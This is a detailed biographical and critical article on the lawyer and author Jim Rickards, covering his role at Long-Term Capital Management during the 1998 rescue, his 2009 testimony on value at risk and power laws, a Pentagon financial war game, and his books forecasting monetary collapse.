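# Jim Rickards: from general counsel of Long-Term Capital Management to author of MoneyGPT

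## Education, banking law and the LTCM rescue, 1969 to 1999

James G. (Jim) Rickards, born in 1951, is an American lawyer and former banker who writes books and newsletters about the collapse of the monetary system. In the 1990s he was general counsel (chief in-house lawyer) of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that came within about a day of default in September 1998. After the attacks of September 2001 he began advising US national security bodies on finance. Since 2011 he has published popular books on currencies, gold and financial crises, and in *MoneyGPT* (2024) he turned to artificial intelligence.

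Rickards's career matters here mainly because he uses it to support his warnings. He asks readers to trust him as someone who watched from the inside as a financial system nearly failed, and his main evidence is his time at LTCM. What he did there is therefore important, as is how much of the story comes from sources other than Rickards.

### Degrees, Citibank and the Iran settlement

Rickards left high school in Cape May, New Jersey, in 1969. He took a BA with honours at Johns Hopkins University in 1973 and an MA in international economics at its School of Advanced International Studies, in Washington, in 1974. He then took a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania, followed by a master's in tax law at New York University. Rickards attached a curriculum vitae listing all four degrees, without dates, to *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (Rickards, 2009), his testimony to a subcommittee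 of the US House of Representatives.

He began his career at Citibank. In *Threat Finance*, an interview published in 2010 by the brokerage newsletter welling@weeden, he said the bank's reach was one attraction. As he remembered it, Citibank had offices in 98 countries in the late 1970s, when the State Department had embassies in about 95, which suggests he worked there around that time. He later worked at Greenwich Capital Markets, a bond dealer in Connecticut. The curriculum vitae describes both posts as senior executive positions but gives no dates for either. It lists events in which Rickards says he "participated directly", including the stock market crash of 1987, the collapse of the investment bank Drexel in 1990 and the Salomon Brothers bond scandal of 1991, but does not specify what he did in each or for whom.

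The earliest event on that list is the release of the American hostages in Iran in January 1981. Bank lawyers were involved because any settlement had to unwind a freeze on Iranian assets. Carswell recounts in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience* that President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets, including those that American banks held abroad, ten days after the hostage-taking of November 1979. According to Time's *Hostage Breakthrough*, Iran and the banks disagreed over the size of the loans and the interest due on the frozen deposits. Representatives of the largest banks met in New York and London for days before twelve people flew to Algiers to advise. The final transfer moved $8 billion overnight. Dozens of attorneys in government and private practice helped, according to ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), which draws on the oral history of a State Department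 lawyer.

Rickards, then a young lawyer at an international bank, could plausibly have had a junior part in the banking or legal work, but nothing more specific is established. His own curriculum vitae gives no task, employer or place, and the biography on Carnegie Council's *James G. Rickards* page states only that he "was involved".

### How LTCM made money

The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* defines a hedge fund as a private investment partnership open only to wealthy individuals and institutions. Edwards points out in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* that the name is misleading because such funds typically speculate, although LTCM did hedge in a sense. John Meriwether, a former vice-chairman of Salomon Brothers, started LTCM in Greenwich, Connecticut, and it began trading in February 1994. His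 partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics, and David Mullins, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

The basic trade paired two similar securities whose prices had drifted apart. Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle (1998), in *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital*, describe an example from 1994, when US Treasury bonds with 29½ years to maturity looked cheap compared with 30-year bonds. LTCM bought $2 billion of the cheaper bond and sold short $2 billion of the more expensive one, which means it sold borrowed bonds in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in interest rates would have little effect, because a loss on one side would roughly match a gain on the other. The trade depended on the two prices converging. Six months later they had, and the fund made a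 $25 million profit.

That is only 1.25% of $2 billion, but LTCM had tied up just $12 million of its own capital in the trade and more than doubled it. The whole business depended on this use of borrowed money, called leverage. Fortune's *A House Built On Sand*, published in October 1998, reports that in 1996 the fund was earning about two-thirds of a cent a year on each dollar invested. With $30 of debt for each dollar of capital, that came to a return of about 20%. Investors earned more than 40% in both 1995 and 1996.

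Leverage multiplies losses in the same way. A fund with $25 of assets for each dollar of capital has borrowed the other $24. If the assets fall by 4%, the fund loses all its capital and has just enough left to cover the debt. A fall of only 2% would leave 50 cents of capital and $24.50 of assets, raising the ratio of assets to capital from 25 to 49 without any new borrowing. Each loss makes the fund more fragile unless it can sell assets.

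LTCM's leverage was close to the level in this example. Fortune puts its debt at the end of 1997 at about $125 billion, on capital of $4.7 billion, and gives the ratio as roughly 25 to 1. The capital had shrunk partly because LTCM had just chosen to return $2.7 billion to investors, without cutting its positions to match. *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, an essay by Fleming and Liu on the Federal Reserve's history site, gives a ratio of 30 to 1 for the end of 1997 and cites the Fortune article, but Fortune's figure of 30 is for 1996.

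The balance sheet also left out most of the fund's derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In a swap, for example, two parties might exchange a fixed rate of interest for a floating one on an agreed sum, called the notional value, which never changes hands. Rickards later put LTCM's swaps at about $1.3 trillion in notional value. The fund could never have lost close to that much, but more than 75 counterparties, the banks and brokers on the other side of the contracts, were relying on it to pay. LTCM often did one half of a trade with one bank and the other half with another, so that neither could see the whole position.

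### August and September 1998

In 1994 LTCM had told investors that, if it aimed for a return of 25% in a year, the chance of losing 20% or more was one in 100. Rickards later blamed risk models of this kind for the disaster. The losses began in May and June 1998 and became serious on 17 August, when Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on its debt. Investors everywhere sold risky bonds and bought US Treasuries. LTCM had bet in many countries that the gap in yield between the two would narrow. It widened in all of them at once, so spreading the bets gave no protection.

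On 21 August alone the fund lost about half a billion dollars. Over the whole month it lost 44% of its capital, leaving about $2.3 billion. Meriwether and his partners tried and failed to raise new money from Warren Buffett, George Soros and others. By 23 September the fund's capital was down to around $600 million, while *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks to Ante* (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) put its assets at somewhat more than $80 billion. At that ratio, over 130 to 1, a fall of less than 1% in the value of the assets would have wiped out the remaining capital.

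The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no authority over hedge funds. On 1 October its president, William McDonough, told a House committee why it had acted anyway. According to McDonough (1998), counterparties might have lost several billion dollars in a default, but he was more worried about the wider markets. If dozens of firms had tried to close out their contracts with LTCM at once, prices would have moved sharply against investors who had never dealt with the fund. Some credit markets might have stopped working for a day or more, and American companies would have paid more to borrow. McDonough added that he might have judged differently in calmer markets. Even the bankers who paid for the rescue were unsure how large the risk was, and Herbert Allison, the president of Merrill Lynch, said afterwards that it "wasn't worth a jump into the abyss" to find out.

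The rescue took four days:

- On Sunday 20 September Peter Fisher, the head of the New York Fed's markets group, went to Greenwich with a Treasury official, and the partners took them through the fund's positions.
- Early on Tuesday 22 September Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. UBS joined them later. Working groups looked at whether firms could take over LTCM's positions directly, found that they could not, and fell back on a consortium of creditors. That evening Allison put the plan to a larger group at the New York Fed: 16 firms, $250 million each.
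- On Wednesday morning Buffett, with Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG, offered $250 million for the fund and a further $3.75 billion to keep it going. The offer would have removed Meriwether's team. It lapsed at 12.30 p.m. without an acceptance.
- The creditors resumed at about 1 p.m. and settled at about 6 p.m. Two firms refused, among them Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades. Eleven put in $300 million each and three put in smaller sums.

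Fourteen firms put a total of $3.625 billion into LTCM. In return they took 90% of the fund and control of its trading, leaving 10%, worth about $400 million, to the existing investors. The partners' stakes, valued at $1.6 billion early in the year, were worth $30 million by November. The firms had their money back by the end of 1999.

None of this money was public. McDonough testified that the Federal Reserve spent nothing and guaranteed nothing. It contributed only a meeting room and its influence in inviting the participants. Shirreff's *The eve of destruction* raises the hostile interpretation that Wall Street's "crony capitalists, backed by the taxpayer" had looked after one of their own, but the claim of taxpayer backing is wrong.

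### The "principal negotiator" claim

Rickards told the House subcommittee in 2009 that he had been "principal negotiator of the Wall Street rescue plan", and a page later that he had "negotiated the bail out". Five months later he used almost the same words to welling@weeden. HuffPost then wrote that, as the firm's top lawyer, he had negotiated the terms of the $3.6 billion deal. The Carnegie Council biography and his publisher's author page, Penguin Random House's *James Rickards*, also call him "principal negotiator". None of these three sources independently confirms his account, because HuffPost relied on the welling@weeden interview and the other two are author biographies.

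Four accounts of the rescue from 1998 do not name Rickards. McDonough's testimony goes through the events almost hour by hour, and Fortune reported Buffett's side of the story. Two Wall Street Journal articles, by Raghavan and Pacelle in September and by Siconolfi and colleagues in November, describe who spoke in the room and what they offered.

Fisher called the first meeting about the rescue and warned the bankers about a default. Allison presented the terms. Jon Corzine of Goldman Sachs and David Komansky of Merrill Lynch persuaded the reluctant firms to join. The hardest bargaining was among the creditors, over how much each should pay. LTCM had little part in the negotiation.

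The creditors also negotiated with the fund itself. McDonough briefly mentions that members of the core group telephoned LTCM on the evening of 22 September to discuss the terms, with no Federal Reserve official on the call. Reviewing those terms and the later contracts, and telling the partners what they could legally sign, was a general counsel's work, and Rickards quite likely led it. Reporters pursuing Buffett and two Nobel laureates had little reason to write about the lawyer. LTCM had little bargaining power, since without the money it could not have met the next day's demands from its lenders. When Lawrence Hilibrand, one of the partners, came with his own lawyer to ask for help with personal debts, Corzine turned him down.

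The claim is believable if it means that Rickards was the lead lawyer on LTCM's side, though these 1998 accounts do not confirm even that. It is wrong if it means that he put the rescue together. Rickards himself credited Fisher with calling in the banks, in a webcast quoted in CFA Institute's *The Incredible Untold Story about How the Financial World Almost Ended* (2013). His memory of the details was imprecise. He said Fisher had breakfast with Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers the day after the visit to Greenwich, whereas McDonough placed Merrill Lynch at the breakfast and dated it two days after the visit. Rickards also said that every stock market in the world would have closed, which goes well beyond what McDonough told Congress.

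Rickards probably appears once in the 1998 reporting, unnamed, in accounts of Buffett's failed bid. Fortune reports that when the bid arrived, Meriwether spoke briefly with "LTCM's in-house lawyer" and then told McDonough that he had no authority to sell without a vote of the fund's other partners. Siconolfi and colleagues quote him as saying, "Our lawyers said we can't do this." Buffett's lawyers thought the sale was workable, and Buffett believed that the partners simply disliked his terms. McDonough felt he could not dismiss the legal objection and went back to the creditors. If the lawyer was Rickards, as his title suggests, his advice helped to rule out the only alternative to the consortium, and the partners kept their jobs for the time being.

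## Risk models, national security work and the Pentagon war game, 1999 to 2010

Few of Rickards's moves after LTCM have firm dates. In his 2009 curriculum vitae, he listed senior executive posts at Caxton Associates, another hedge fund, and OptiMark, a trading-technology firm, but gave no years or duties for either. OptiMark ran an alternative trading system for shares, and one of its executives said in Euromoney's article *Optimark* that the system would find the best possible price for every trade. Rickards also wrote that he had founded several hedge funds but did not name them.

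Rickards's work at Omnis, a scientific consultancy in McLean, Virginia, is better documented. Omnis was founded in 2004, his unit began operating in early 2007, and by 2009 he was senior managing director for market intelligence. He told welling@weeden that the unit studied financial markets for signs of what foreign governments intended. His example was China, which in 2009 had been moving its holdings of US government debt into shorter maturities and had just reversed course. The clients he was free to name included the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Navy and the Director of National Intelligence.

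### The CIA project

Rickards traces this work to the attacks of September 2001. His curriculum vitae dates his national security missions "since 2001", but in the welling@weeden interview he gave 2002 and described the early work as something like a volunteer effort. The dates are close enough that both are consistent with his account.

Rickards has since given a more dramatic account in a newsletter, Fat Tail Daily, where he writes that the CIA wanted to know whether unusual stock market activity could predict terrorists' next moves. The idea is that someone who knows of a coming attack might bet against the shares it would hurt, leaving a trace in prices beforehand. He says he joined the team that pioneered this method, which it called MARKINT, short for market intelligence.

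A project of that name did exist. In slides for a US intelligence research agency, made about ten years after the attacks, Omnis described the MARKINT Project as a post-9/11 effort with more than 170 participants. The slides mention neither the CIA nor Rickards, but his absence means little because they list only the current team, and by then a colleague, Christina Ray, held his old job title. His part in the project is plausible, but only his own account supports the claims about the CIA's role and his importance. Omnis offered its own signals of abnormal trading but cited no case in which one had warned of an attack.

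### The war game of March 2009

In 2008 Rickards took part in a Defense Department seminar on economic warfare and sovereign wealth funds, which invest governments' spare reserves, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his first book, *Currency Wars*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense hosted a larger exercise on 17 and 18 March 2009 at the Warfare Analysis Laboratory in Laurel, Maryland, part of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Politico's report on the exercise, which CBS News carried as *Pentagon Preps For Economic Warfare*, drew on three participants. A laboratory spokesperson confirmed that the exercise was the first purely economic war game held there.

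Hedge-fund managers, professors and bankers played the game while military and intelligence officers watched. The players formed five teams: the United States, Russia, China, East Asia and "all others". Rickards told The Blaze that the teams could fight only with financial weapons such as stocks, bonds, currencies, gold and reserves (*Pentagon Has Been 'War Gaming' for Economic Disaster Since Early '09*, 2010). The organisers confronted them with crises including the collapse of North Korea, Russian manipulation of natural gas prices and rising tension between China and Taiwan. A group of referees, the White Cell, decided the effect of each move.

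China came out ahead, largely because the American and Russian teams spent the two days damaging each other. The United States was still the largest economy, but in a weaker position. The referees decided the effect of every move, so the result reflects the judgement of the people in the room and is poor evidence of how real markets would react. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who attended, said the purpose was to discover issues and "not really to predict the future". He left doubting the common view that China would never use its dollar holdings as a weapon. He thought it could sell them gradually without wiping out its own savings.

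Accounts differ on Rickards's role in the war game. Politico did not name him. The Blaze, which had an e-mail from him, called him a participant. His Carnegie Council biography calls him "the facilitator" of the Pentagon's first financial war games, and the summary of a talk he gave there, *Currency Wars* (Carnegie Council, 2012), says he helped design the game and played in it. A consultant to the Secretary of Defense's office could well have done all three, but only his own biographies and talks support the larger roles. He again differs from the contemporary report on the number of teams, which he gives as six in *Rickards* (2020), an article on financial warfare. He may have been including the referees.

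### Attacks by hedge fund, gold and Treasury bond

A week after the game, at a symposium organised by the same laboratory, Rickards presented a paper on how an enemy might carry out such an attack. It appeared that autumn as Rickards (2009), in *Economic Security and National Security*.

Its cheapest scenario uses hedge funds as cover. A hostile government or terrorist group sets up ten funds in different cities with $100 million each. Each fund borrows through derivatives at 100 to 1, which gives the group $100 billion of trading positions for $1 billion, less than the price of a warship. The funds then all sell American shares at once, outside normal hours when there are few buyers, and count on frightened investors to sell too. Rickards concedes that the money alone could not destroy a market, but argues that an enemy might gain simply by being able to threaten it.

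For the second scenario, Rickards wrote a fictional press release from Russia's central bank, dated 13 May 2010. Russia announces a new currency and promises to exchange each unit for a kilogram of gold. It stores the gold in Zurich and Singapore and puts the currency under English law, so that foreigners need not trust Russian courts. From that day, buyers of Russian oil and gas must pay in the new currency. Russia also offers to buy unlimited gold with its US Treasury bonds. Rickards expected gold to rise from about $1,000 an ounce to $4,000 and the dollar to lose its place as the main reserve currency. He argued that Russia would not have to buy all the world's gold, because a credible bid for the next ounce sets the price of every other ounce.

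That holds only while the bidder can keep buying. By Rickards's own figures, Russia had about $200 billion in liquid dollars, enough for some 1,500 tonnes at $4,000 an ounce, and the United States had 4,600 tonnes in Fort Knox. Washington could have sold Russia all the gold it could afford, at four times the market price, and kept two-thirds of the Fort Knox stock. The damage to ordinary Americans also depends on the assumption that an ounce of gold will always buy 25 barrels of oil, so that the dollar price of oil quadruples as soon as gold's does. Nothing in the plan forces oil producers outside Russia to keep to that ratio.

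In the third scenario, China sells $100 billion of its longest-dated Treasury bonds and says that more sales may follow. American interest rates jump, and mortgages and company loans become more expensive. The usual objection is that China would be destroying the value of its own savings of over $1 trillion. Rickards replied that China could hold the rest of its bonds until they matured and get every dollar back, like a homeowner who ignores a fall in house prices because he never means to move. But he also thought that the attack might end in hyperinflation, in which case those dollars would buy very little. China could avoid the initial loss with a slower method, reinvesting in one-year bills as its long bonds mature. Long-term rates would then drift up because long-term bonds would have lost a buyer.

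Rickards thought the United States had some means of defending itself. A 1977 emergency powers act lets the president block transactions and freeze or confiscate foreign assets, and he said it was known as the "nuclear option" of financial regulation. He was gloomier about the economy, and warned that output could shrink by 20% or more over several years. It actually fell by about 4%, and growth resumed in the second half of 2009.

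### What value at risk measures

On 10 September 2009, Rickards presented the theory behind the paper to Congress, testifying to a House subcommittee on the role of risk models in the financial crisis. He criticized value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period at a stated probability. A bank with a one-day VaR of $200 million at 99% expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The figure does not show how much more it could lose on those days. LTCM's one-in-100 estimate of 1994 was the same kind of figure.

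Another witness, the former hedge-fund risk manager Richard Bookstaber, explained how a simple version works (Bookstaber, 2009, *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*). A bank lists everything it holds and looks up how each holding moved on each of the past 250 trading days. It works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of those days and ranks the results. The 25th worst result is the loss the bank can expect to exceed on one day in ten. The bank then smooths the results by fitting a bell curve to them.

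The subcommittee that heard Rickards noted in its briefing paper that Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, gave VaR a key role in deciding how much capital large banks must hold. A bank with a low VaR could therefore justify borrowing more.

Rickards told the subcommittee that VaR rests on three assumptions, all of them false:

- **Markets are efficient.** Investors act rationally, and prices absorb all news smoothly and at once. Rickards answered that investors follow the herd and that prices jump, which leaves no chance to sell on the way down.
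- **Prices follow a random walk.** Tomorrow's move does not depend on yesterday's. In his view investors often ignore news for long periods and then react to it all together, mainly because others are doing so.
- **Risk follows a bell curve.** Small moves are common and extreme ones almost impossible. He said that studies of prices had shown this to be wrong since the early 1960s, and that a power law (his "power curve") fits better.

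### Bell curves and power laws

The third assumption is the easiest to test with numbers. If daily share returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, about two days in three bring a move of less than 1% either way. A fall of 5% or more should then come about once in 14,000 years of trading, and a fall of 10% about once in 500 billion billion years.

Under a power law, frequency declines much more slowly as falls get larger. With an exponent of 3, a common estimate for shares, doubling the size of a fall divides its frequency by eight (2 × 2 × 2), so a 20% fall is one sixty-fourth as frequent as a 5% fall. On 19 October 1987 the American market fell 22.6% in a day. Falls of that size should be about 92 times rarer than 5% falls, which is unusual but still frequent enough to plan for.

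Rickards was right on the main point but imprecise about the details. He told Congress that a bell curve would allow crashes like that of 1987 once every 1,000 years or so, after putting it at once every 100 years in the March paper. Under a bell curve such crashes would be far rarer than either figure, so he understated his own case. He also said that a power law has fewer small events than a bell curve. But share returns with fat tails, meaning more extreme moves than a bell curve allows, usually have more very small moves as well, and fewer middling ones.

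He admitted that power laws are of little use for prediction, and compared them to earthquake science. Nobody can predict when a magnitude 8 earthquake will strike, but engineers know that one is possible and build for it.

### Critical states

Rickards borrowed the idea of criticality from physics to explain why markets have fat tails. A small disturbance dies out in a subcritical system, is about as likely to spread as to fade in a critical one, and can bring down the whole system in a supercritical one. For example, a lump of uranium on a desk is harmless, but the same amount explodes in the right shape and arrangement.

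His clearest illustration, from the welling@weeden interview, is a theatre in which five people suddenly run for the exit. Everyone else has a threshold, the number of people who must leave before they follow. If the lowest threshold is 10, nobody follows. But if 10 people have a threshold of 5, 100 have a threshold of 12 and 300 have a threshold of 50, the first five bring out the 10, those 15 bring out the 100, and those 115 bring out the 300, so 415 people leave in all. The outcomes differ because of how the thresholds are distributed, which no one in the theatre can see.

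This explains well how a panic can spread from a small cause, but it is harder to show that markets really are in a critical state. Rickards argued first that power laws appear in many complex systems, such as forest fires and earthquakes. But several quite different processes can produce a power law, so finding one in market prices does not identify the cause. He also argued that the theory fits how markets behave. In the March paper he compared LTCM, which lost $4 billion in four weeks and nearly caused a collapse, with Amaranth, a hedge fund that lost $6 billion in one week in 2006 with little wider effect. He held that the system was critical both times and that the losses happened to spread in the first case and die out in the second. Because the theory fits both outcomes equally well, it is difficult to refute and gives a regulator little to look for.

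Bookstaber described a more specific mechanism. When prices fall in a market crowded with indebted investors, lenders demand more cash, and the investors have to sell. If that market freezes, they sell whatever else they own, which spreads the losses to markets with no economic connection to the first. Bookstaber argued that LTCM failed this way. The fund had little at stake in Russia, but other investors who lost money there sold their Danish mortgage bonds, which LTCM also held. A regulator could measure debts and overlapping positions, unlike a critical state.

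### Bulkheads and the three reforms

The policy part of the testimony focused on size. Rickards asked the subcommittee to imagine a ship whose hold is divided into three compartments by watertight bulkheads. A hole in the hull floods one compartment, and the ship stays afloat. Removing the bulkheads only triples the connected space, but it raises the chance that the same hole sinks the ship from practically zero to practically 100%.

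Congress and the regulators, he said, had removed three bulkheads from the financial system. In 1999 Congress repealed the Glass-Steagall Act, which since the 1930s had kept deposit banks apart from investment banks. A law of 2000 freed many derivatives from regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large brokers go from about $15 of assets per dollar of capital to $30 or more. He proposed to put all three back:

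1. A modern Glass-Steagall Act would separate deposit-taking banks from risky trading.
2. All derivatives would trade on exchanges, with limits on positions, public prices and cash deposits against losses.
3. Banks could hold no more than $8 of assets per dollar of capital and brokers no more than $15, counting most positions now kept off the balance sheet.

The third reform is the easiest to defend because the case for it doesn't require a model of probabilities. At leverage of 30 to 1, a 3.3% fall in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its capital. At 15 to 1 it takes a fall of 6.7%, and at 8 to 1 it takes 12.5%. The case for the first reform is weaker. Rickards called 1934 to 1999 a golden age of separated banking, but the crash of 1987 and the failure of LTCM both happened in that period. Neither LTCM nor Lehman Brothers was a deposit bank.

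He also made a much stronger claim, that ten times the derivatives may mean 10,000 times the risk. He never defined risk in this sense or derived the number. If losses follow a power law with exponent 3 and the size of the system caps the largest one, raising the cap from 10 to 100 times the smallest loss makes the worst case ten times as bad. The average loss rises by only about 1%, because the newly possible losses are so rare. If every loss instead grows in proportion to the system, the average rises tenfold. Risk would have to grow with the fourth power of size to reach 10,000 times.

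Rickards said that the multiple depends on the slope of the power curve. A steeper slope means that large events are rarer, but it gives no rule for how risk grows with the size of the system. The ship example shows that removing a barrier can make a survivable accident fatal, which is a good argument for barriers but does not provide that rule either.

### The defence of the models

Gregg Berman, who testified beside Rickards, worked for RiskMetrics, the company that J.P. Morgan had set up to spread VaR, and so had a commercial interest in it. In *The Financial Crisis, VaR, and Banking Capital*, Berman (2009) attributed common fallacies about VaR to poor implementations. He wrote that early VaR models relied on the bell curve because computers were slow, and that newer simulations did not need it, although many institutions still used the old methods. On that account, Rickards's objection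 to the bell curve applies only to the older versions. Berman thought the crisis had been foreseeable, but banks had failed to work out what a long fall in house prices would do to the securities they owned, and using a different curve would not have corrected that.

Berman came close to agreeing with Rickards on bank capital, however. He said VaR suits short-term moves in working markets but should not be used to set how much capital a bank needs to survive a disaster. He said regulators should choose the disasters themselves, such as a further 10% fall in house prices, and ask each bank what it would lose.

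Bookstaber thought VaR a good measure of risk "except when it really matters". As far as he knew, everyone in financial risk management was aware of fat tails and so already knew that bell curves are wrong. He also denied that VaR was central to the crisis. Some banks had let their stocks of mortgage securities grow from a few billion dollars to 30 or 40 billion in plain view, and many of the worst assets were never in the VaR calculation. Regulators had set the capital for those assets by credit rating. This is the most damaging point against Rickards, who told Congress that quantitative risk models were "the heart of the matter". It does not weaken the case for his third reform, and Bookstaber himself favoured simple limits on leverage.

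*Viewpoint*, an American Banker article published after the hearing, went further and argued that the models were not to blame at all. It said that no large bank or regulator had expected house prices to fall by 20% to 70% within two years, and that many models would have forecast heavy losses if given the right assumptions. That is true, but if a model predicts a disaster only after someone has thought of it, a low figure from the model is no reason to let a bank borrow more. Regulators had used low VaR figures as a reason to do so.

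Rickards wanted to ban banks from using VaR, though he told the subcommittee he didn't care if a small hedge fund used "voodoo". He later suggested that every hedge fund send its positions once a week to a secure government facility, where analysts would load them into a covariance matrix, a table of how each holding moves with every other. Berman pointed out that this "sort of sounds like VaR". He was right about the matrix, since VaR is built from volatility and correlation. The data would be useful even without the matrix. Bookstaber also wanted a regulator to collect the positions and debts of the large investment firms, because no single firm can see where the others have crowded into the same positions.

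## Books, newsletters and forecasts, 2011 to 2023

Rickards published eight books between 2011 and 2022. In nearly all of them, he argues that the financial system has grown too large for anyone to control, for the power-law reasons he gave Congress. He sees faith in the dollar as the system's weak point and predicts that when people lose that faith, those who own gold will fare best. The trigger he describes changes from book to book, from rival central banks in 2011 to broken supply chains in 2022.

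### Currency Wars

*Currency Wars* (2011) opens with the Pentagon game of 2009 and then turns to monetary history. Rickards explained currency wars in a talk at the Carnegie Council in January 2012. When growth is scarce, a government may try to take some from its trading partners by making its own currency cheaper. If Indonesia is choosing between Boeing and Airbus, a cheaper dollar favours Boeing, and the United States gains exports and jobs. But Americans then pay more for imports. Other countries respond by devaluing their own currencies, then by limiting the movement of capital, and eventually by imposing tariffs.

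Rickards counts three currency wars. In the first, from 1921 to 1936, Germany, France, Belgium, Britain and the United States devalued in turn. The second, from 1967 to 1987, included President Nixon's decision in 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold. The third began in 2010, when the Federal Reserve started a second round of quantitative easing (QE), which means creating money to buy bonds. China was holding the yuan close to the dollar, so its central bank had to print yuan to buy the dollars that exporters brought home. Prices rose in China until it let the yuan strengthen. Rickards thought the Fed was using QE mainly to weaken the dollar in this way.

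*Book Review*, from the American money manager Fisher Investments, is the most hostile of the reviews. It objects that the book's definition of a currency war covers almost any change in interest rates, and that Rickards offers no evidence that Germany inflated its currency on purpose in the 1920s. It also points out that the dollar fell only very briefly after the Fed announced the second round of QE, and was later higher than before the announcement. Rickards's answer was that the Fed wanted a weak dollar but wasn't getting one because frightened investors were moving money out of Europe. That is consistent with his claim about the Fed's motive, but it also makes QE look like a poor weapon.

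In the Naval War College Review, Fuller and Whitten (2012) judged the rules of the book's war game unrealistic and its results inconclusive, though useful for designing later games. A reviewer for the State Bank of Pakistan's research bulletin found the idea that a country can attack its rivals by manipulating its own currency interesting, since one might expect it to counterfeit theirs instead.

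The book ends with four possible futures for the dollar. It might share its role with several other currencies, give way to a currency issued by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), or return to gold. The fourth was chaos, which Rickards thought most likely. He wanted to break up the big banks, ban derivatives and have a commission study the gold standard. But he preferred what he called "King Dollar" to a gold standard. This was the policy of the 1980s, when high interest rates made dollars worth holding.

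He had changed his mind since 2009 about China attacking through its Treasury bonds. He now said China would not try to dump them, because the president could have the Fed freeze China's accounts with one phone call.

### Why he expected the SDR to take over

The Special Drawing Right (SDR) is a reserve asset that the IMF issues to its member states. Its value follows a basket of major currencies. Companies and private investors cannot hold SDRs, but a government can exchange them with another member for dollars or euros and spend those.

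Rickards's case for the SDR starts from 2008, when the Fed created enough dollars to stop the panic. He expected another panic within a few years, too big for the Fed to handle. The IMF would then issue SDRs to its members on a huge scale. He pointed to an IMF paper that set out a ten-year plan for a market in SDR bonds and named potential buyers and sellers. Oil exporters and multinational companies would eventually set prices in SDRs, and the IMF would cut the dollar's weight in the basket to make room for the yuan.

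The yuan did join, in October 2016, with a weight of about 11%. Rickards deserves credit for that forecast, but the yuan's weight came mostly from a reduction in the euro's. The dollar's weight slipped from 41.9% to 41.7%, and in 2022 the IMF raised it to 43.4%.

The Fed handled the next big panic, in March 2020. It expanded its balance sheet by about $3 trillion in three months and lent dollars to foreign central banks. The IMF made its largest ever issue of SDRs, worth $650 billion, in August 2021, 17 months after the panic. The IMF's rules also require 85% of the votes for a general issue of SDRs, and the United States holds over 16%, so the SDR can replace the dollar only if Washington agrees.

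### The Death of Money

*The Death of Money* (2014) focuses more on America's rivals. Institutional Investor's *James Rickards Warns Weak Dollar Vulnerable to Collapse* includes an extract in which Rickards and other financiers brief a Pentagon strategist, Andy Marshall, in 2012. According to the extract, China had more than $3 trillion in dollar investments, so every 10% fall in the dollar would move $300 billion of wealth from China to the United States. Rickards doubted that China would tolerate this for long and thought it might use its growing stock of gold against the dollar.

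According to *The Death of Money*, a favourable Cato Institute review of the book, Rickards also saw no way to reduce American debt relative to national income. Deflation would leave income growing too slowly, and inflation would push up the interest the government pays. His remedy was a gold-backed SDR, which the United States and the IMF would introduce together. He advised readers to divide their savings among gold, land, fine art, alternative funds and cash.

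Cato's reviewer, who already expected a collapse, called *The Death of Money* the best book on the subject and found almost no errors. He complained that Rickards had left out one way to avoid it, deep cuts in government spending, presumably because no politician would make them. Kovalszky (2015), reviewing the book for the Hungarian central bank's journal, praised its accuracy in terms so close to Cato's that the two reviews may not be independent. Kovalszky also found the book "overly apocalyptic" and most of its solutions extreme.

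CAIA Association's *Death of the Dollar* (2014) called Rickards "level-headed" and repeated, without objection, his claim that official figures understated American inflation, which he put at up to 9% a year. The 9% figure cannot be right, because national income was growing by about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. Real output would therefore have been shrinking by about 5% a year while employers were adding more than two million jobs a year.

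To explain the missing inflation, Rickards also suggested that a rate of 1% might combine 10% inflation with 9% deflation, The American Spectator reports. Some prices always rise while others fall, but nobody can measure two such opposing forces separately, so any official figure would fit the theory.

### From gold to supply chains, 2015 to 2022

*The Big Drop* (2015) is an investment guide from the publisher of his newsletter.

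*The New Case for Gold* (2016) argues that gold is still money and answers the usual objections, such as that there is too little of it. Rickards advised putting about 10% of investable savings into physical gold. Since 2012 he had raised his estimate of its proper price from $7,000 to $10,000 an ounce, while the market price had fallen from about $1,700 to about $1,200.

*The Road to Ruin*, also from 2016, predicts that in the next crisis governments will freeze the financial system instead of rescuing it, by closing exchanges and blocking withdrawals. Rickards recommends holding some wealth outside the banks. But in the panic of March 2020 the Fed lent freely, and when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the US government guaranteed all its deposits.

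*The Road to Ruin* is subtitled "The Global Elites' Secret Plan for the Next Financial Crisis". Rickards had been more careful in 2012, when he told the Carnegie Council that by "elites" he meant finance ministers and central bankers, not "deep, dark conspiracies". In the book, he claims that these elites use climate change as a "stalking horse" for global taxation and global government, including a world currency.

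Critics call this a conspiracy theory because it explains a public policy by a hidden, coordinated purpose. Many officials openly favour carbon taxes and stronger international bodies, but that doesn't show that they are using the climate as a pretext and working to a common plan, and Rickards would have to show both. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 also fits his claim poorly, since it lets each country set its own target and imposes no tax.

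*Aftermath* (2019) adds a warning about index funds, which buy every share in a market whatever its price. Rickards feared that in a crash these funds would all have to sell and few active investors would be left to buy. The book again recommends gold and other assets outside the stock market.

*The New Great Depression* came out in January 2021, although his publisher's biography dates it to 2020. It argues that the pandemic lockdowns had started a depression that neither the Fed nor government spending could end quickly, because frightened people would save the money. American output returned to its pre-pandemic level within months of publication, and unemployment was below 4% by the end of 2021. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, clear evidence that people were spending.

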